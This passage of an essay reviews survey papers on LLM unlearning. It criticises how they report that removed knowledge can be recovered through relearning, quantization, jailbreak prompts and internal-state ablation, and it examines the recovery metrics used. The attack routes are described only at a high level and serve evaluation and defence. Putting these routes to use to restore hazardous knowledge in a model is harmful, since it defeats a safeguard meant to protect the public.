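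Phrases such as "a technique to erase knowledge" describe an aim, and a specialist will read them that way, but a newcomer could easily think they describe what the technique achieves.

All three abstracts from 2026 mention the problem. Lizzo and Heck still call unlearning "a promising paradigm for selectively removing knowledge", but they list "robustness against adversarial relearning" among the open problems. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar and colleagues write that "none of the families reviewed achieve true forgetting", and that current benchmarks can't certify that removal withstands relearning, jailbreaks and soft prompts. Their abstract is the bluntest of the eight, but it rests on rather narrow evidence, because both of the recovery results that the survey describes in detail come from one paper, by Łucki, Wei and colleagues.

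Xu and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract than in the body of their survey. In the abstract, they write that recovery tests "affect reported outcomes", without saying in which direction, but in the body they write that such tests can overturn apparent success. They also warn in the abstract that the evidence can't establish removal "across external state and subsequent updates", meaning saved memories, stored documents and later changes to the system. A reader might wrongly infer from this that removal from the weights is settled.

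### Ten surveys side by side

The table covers the eight reviews above and two from earlier sections, by Barez and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues. A dash means that a point was not checked for this comparison. "Abstract" shows whether the review's abstract mentions recovery or suppression, and the routes are the same five used throughout.

| Survey | Abstract | Routes named | Recovery figures | Effect on ratings of methods | Limits of the tests stated |
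|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, March 2024 | No | Prompting | None | None in the review of methods | Partly |
| Xu, April 2024 | No | Further training | None | Slight | Partly |
| Barez and colleagues, January 2025 | – | Prompting, internal states, further training | None | Clear: a limitation beside each method | Partly |
| Li, Geng and colleagues, May 2025 | No | All five | None (one in the March version) | None: gradient ascent rated "high" | No |
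| Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | Yes | All except context | One | Clear in the text, none in the labels | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues, October 2025 | No | Prompting, further training, quantization | None for relearning | General warning only | Yes |
| Lizzo and Heck, January 2026 | Yes | Prompting, further training | None | None | Partly |
| Tu and colleagues, March 2026 | – | All five | Two | Slight: RMU credited with high robustness to jailbreaks | – |
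| Shankar and colleagues, July 2026 | Yes | Prompting, further training, internal states | Yes | Strong: no method achieves true forgetting | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, September 2026 | Yes | All five | Only for systems with stored memory | Partial | Yes, in detail |

Two of the columns are simple enough to count by year.

| Year | Abstract mentions recovery or suppression | Survey gives a recovery figure |
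|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 2025 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 2026 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on only eight surveys. Four of the abstracts mention the problem, including all three from 2026. Four abstracts picked at random would include all three about 7% of the time. If we also counted the phrase "insufficient data removal" in the abstract by Qu and colleagues, five abstracts would mention the problem, and five picked at random would include all three about 18% of the time. The surveys also aren't a random sample. Shankar and colleagues set out to write about security, so recovery was bound to be prominent in their abstract.

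The 2026 number in the last column of the count is generous because it includes the figures Xu and colleagues give for chatbots with stored memory. Only two of the four surveys from that year give a figure for recovery from a model's weights.

The table has no row for 2023, or for the surveys by Sijia Liu et al., Zheyuan Liu et al. and Blanco-Justicia et al. The earlier count of adversarial tests covers the two Liu surveys and the 2023 survey by Si et al., but it doesn't show how their abstracts present the methods.

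The readings in both tables were made for this comparison, not taken from a published audit. The closest published equivalent used here is the count by Li, Geng and colleagues. Shankar and colleagues describe it as covering "seven adversarial evaluation categories", which suggests that it counts kinds of test. The count doesn't address what a survey puts first.

### Why the body is franker

This is partly for the harmless reason that survey authors usually present their classification of methods as the main contribution, so they spend the abstract describing it. They discuss evaluation separately, often several chapters later. Li, Geng and colleagues follow this pattern, grading the methods before they turn to adversarial tests.

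In a table of more than a dozen evaluation measures, Xu notes that testing accuracy on the forget set doesn't show whether the model has removed the sensitive data. This is one of the clearest statements of the problem in the early surveys, but it is in a single table cell, where few people will look.

Standard benchmark scores also give survey authors almost no evidence about relearning and quantization, two of the most damaging recovery routes. Li, Geng and colleagues list the adversarial tests that come with eight unlearning benchmarks, including some for models that process images. The tests include rewording, jailbreak prompts and membership inference, but none of the eight entries includes relearning or quantization. The list mentions relearning only for two papers, by Lynch and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, which tested attacks on models using existing benchmarks.

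Survey authors disagree about which benchmarks contain adversarial tests. Li, Geng and colleagues say that TOFU tests models with reworded questions and WMDP with jailbreak prompts, while Shankar and colleagues mark both benchmarks as having no adversarial evaluation. The disagreement over TOFU probably depends on whether a reworded question counts as an attack. For WMDP, it may depend on whether the surveys are describing only the benchmark's questions, which involve no attack, or the whole paper, which also reports an automated prompt attack.

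### Recovery tests in the appendix

Surveys also depend on the papers that introduce new methods, which sometimes report recovery tests in an appendix. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces the method DareU and reports its relearning test in Appendix F.5.4. In the test, Llama-2 models that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors were trained again on the forgotten text. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" quickly regained the knowledge. DareU resisted relearning better, but not as well as a model retrained without those authors.

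This test is useful because it compares several methods with a retrained model under the same attack. The result is also good for DareU, so its developers had no obvious reason to hide it, and lack of space seems a more likely explanation. The developers of BLADE, a method from August 2026, also put their relearning test in an appendix (E.3), where they use the word "suffer" about their own method. That placement is more misleading, whatever the reason for it, because a survey author who takes only the paper's headline scores will miss the method's main weakness.

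*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), by contrast, reports jailbreak and quantization tests in its main text. Its own method, FOM-UL, had the lowest jailbreak recovery score, at 11.6%, compared with 16.5% and 19.8% for two rivals. The same section reports that unlearning is generally weaker when models are stored with 4 bits rather than 8. A paper can therefore easily present an unwelcome result next to a favourable one, and survey authors who look for recovery tests will find some in the main text of papers.

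Shankar and colleagues state that brief further training can restore forgotten knowledge, but they cite the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues rather than an experiment. In their introduction, they write that this survey didn't examine robustness. The reference is probably misnumbered, since the numbers they give for at least three other surveys also lead to the wrong works. Their claim about relearning is correct, but readers who want to check it have to find the experiment another way.

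### Figures on different scales

A better excuse for leaving recovery figures out of a survey is that they are hard to compare. The invented model from the opening section scored 60% before unlearning and 50% after the further training. An experimenter could truthfully report that it returned to 83% of its original accuracy, that it recovered 71% of what it had lost, or that it recovered 29% after allowing for new learning.

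Later papers can cite real figures without their definitions. Deeb and Roger's 88%, like the 83% above, is a share of the accuracy before unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites this result as "recovery rates exceeding 88%". The word "exceeding" makes the result sound stronger. Because the citation also leaves out the reference to original accuracy, a reader could mistake 88% for the share of lost knowledge that was recovered, which would be a lower figure.

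The relearning chart for DareU has a different limitation. It shows how much each model's word overlap with the forgotten answers rose during the extra training. Every model starts at zero on the chart, which makes the speed of relearning easy to compare but hides the actual scores before and after training. A model that still scores 0.4 after unlearning has less room to rise than one that scores zero, so a smaller gain might partly reflect weaker forgetting.

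Some figures are easier to use. Shankar and colleagues report an attack by Łucki and colleagues that removed certain directions from a model's internal states without changing its weights. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They don't give the score after unlearning, which the recovered fraction requires, but here it hardly matters. With $u$ as the unlearned score, the fraction is

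$$\frac{64.7-u}{64.4-u}$$

This is very close to 1 for any $u$ well below 64.4, so a full recovery, unlike a partial one, is easy to report even when one of the scores is missing.

A shared benchmark would help with the partial cases. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses a single recovery rate, the proportion of unlearned knowledge that an attack restores, for repeated sampling, quantization, and repeating the key words of a question. The third attack is based on the theory that unlearning mainly reduces the model's attention to those words. A survey author could put these results in one table without converting them. However, the benchmark doesn't include further training, so the table would omit a method that has produced some of the largest recoveries.

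Its measure of forgetting also shows that a common formula doesn't solve every problem. With $\text{Acc}$ as accuracy on a set of questions, forget quality is

$$FQ = 1-\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{unlearned}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

The ratio adjusts for models' different starting scores. But on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, it could make one model appear to have forgotten more thoroughly than another even if both were guessing. A model that fell from 60% to 25% would get a forget quality of 58%, and one that fell from 80% to 25% would get 69%.

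These difficulties are a good reason not to rank methods by a single recovery score, but they don't justify leaving out figures altogether. A survey could include a table with one row per experiment, listing the model, the unlearning method, the attack, the text used for any further training, the raw scores, and the control's score if there was one. Readers could then judge each result separately, without having to compare a relearning test on invented authors with a quantization test on Harry Potter.

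### Classifying methods or judging them

A survey author could reply that the job is to organize the literature, not to decide which methods work. This is a fair defence of a plain classification, particularly in early 2024, when there were few recovery experiments to report. Survey authors also rarely have the means to settle a dispute, and Li, Geng and colleagues ran no experiments. Repeating every alarming recovery figure without checking the controls could also mislead readers, as the soft-token attacks showed.

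The defence is much weaker when the authors offer their survey as a guide to choosing a method, as most of these do. Readers who rely on such advice need to know how easily someone could undo each method. Qiu and colleagues call their classification "usage-oriented", Ren and colleagues hope to "guide policy decisions around data removal and privacy", and Xu expects policymakers among the readers. Li, Geng and colleagues go further and grade the methods, so they can't claim to have left the judging to others.

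Reporting an experiment also commits an author to less than judging a method does. An author can write that experimenters recovered knowledge after gradient ascent, and describe the test, without judging gradient ascent itself. Barez and colleagues listed limitations beside each method, in no more than a few words per row.

Lack of space also doesn't explain why some abstracts leave out recovery. Lizzo and Heck mention relearning in four words, and Ren and colleagues express their doubt about removal in part of a sentence. Li, Geng and colleagues could have used a single clause to summarize their section on adversarial tests, and Qiu and colleagues could have used one to state their conclusion that many methods only suppress what a model expresses.
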